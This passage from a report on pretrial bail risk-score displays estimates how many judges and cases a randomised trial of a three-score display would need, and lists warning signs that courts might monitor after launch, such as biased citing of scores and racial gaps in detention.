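| Randomise cases, analyse everyone | 4,300 | 14,400 | Any number |
| Randomise judges, analyse only conflicts | 7,400 | 24,800 | 75 |

Collecting more cases from each judge barely reduces the number of judges needed. Even with 500 conflict cases each, the trial would need 65 judges per arm. The four large courts in Esthappan's study had only 61 judges hearing bail cases in total, so a trial that randomises judges would have to cover a whole state or several counties. The design in which judges switch displays would need fewer judges, though the number depends on how consistent each judge is from one period to the next.

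A single mid-sized county would have trouble finding enough cases even for the simplest design. A sample the size of Dane County's interim data would contain about 570 conflicts, or 285 per arm. That is just about enough to detect a fall in detention from 30% to 20%, a much larger effect than the single-score studies suggest. A smaller trial could still help show which scores judges cite, but a court shouldn't treat a finding of "no significant difference" as proof that the display is harmless.

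### Warning signs after launch

If a court adopts the display, it should keep collecting the same data. The single-score studies suggest what to look for:

- Judges cite the highest score when they detain people and the lowest when they release them, and hardly ever mention the middle one. This would suggest that the scores are serving as justifications.
- Detention rises among defendants on whom the instruments disagree but not among those on whom they agree. Judges may be treating the conflict itself as a danger sign.
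- Among people with the same three scores, judges detain Black or poor defendants more often than others. Every conflict leaves more room for discretion, and the studies of Kentucky and Virginia found racial gaps in how judges used it.
- Judges become harsher for several weeks after a widely reported crime by someone on release.
- Judges stop mentioning the scores, or the time they spend on the report falls to a few seconds.
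- The share of defendants with conflicting scores changes suddenly. The cause may be a new version of one instrument or a change in how staff record housing, not a change in the defendants.
- Scores are often missing at certain times. In Douglas County, the tool ran once a day and never produced scores for some reports that came in after 5 pm.

Small courts will see false alarms because their detention rates vary by chance. With 100 conflict cases a month and a true detention rate of 30%, the monthly rate will range from about 21% to 39%, and the quarterly rate from about 25% to 35%. The court should decide beforehand how large a change will trigger a review and who may withdraw the display.

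Comparing the figures before and after launch won't show what caused a change, because crime, bail law and the judges themselves change too. To address this, a court could keep using the old single-score report in a randomly chosen tenth of judges' working weeks. If detention rose equally in weeks with the old report and weeks with the new display, the display would probably not be the cause.
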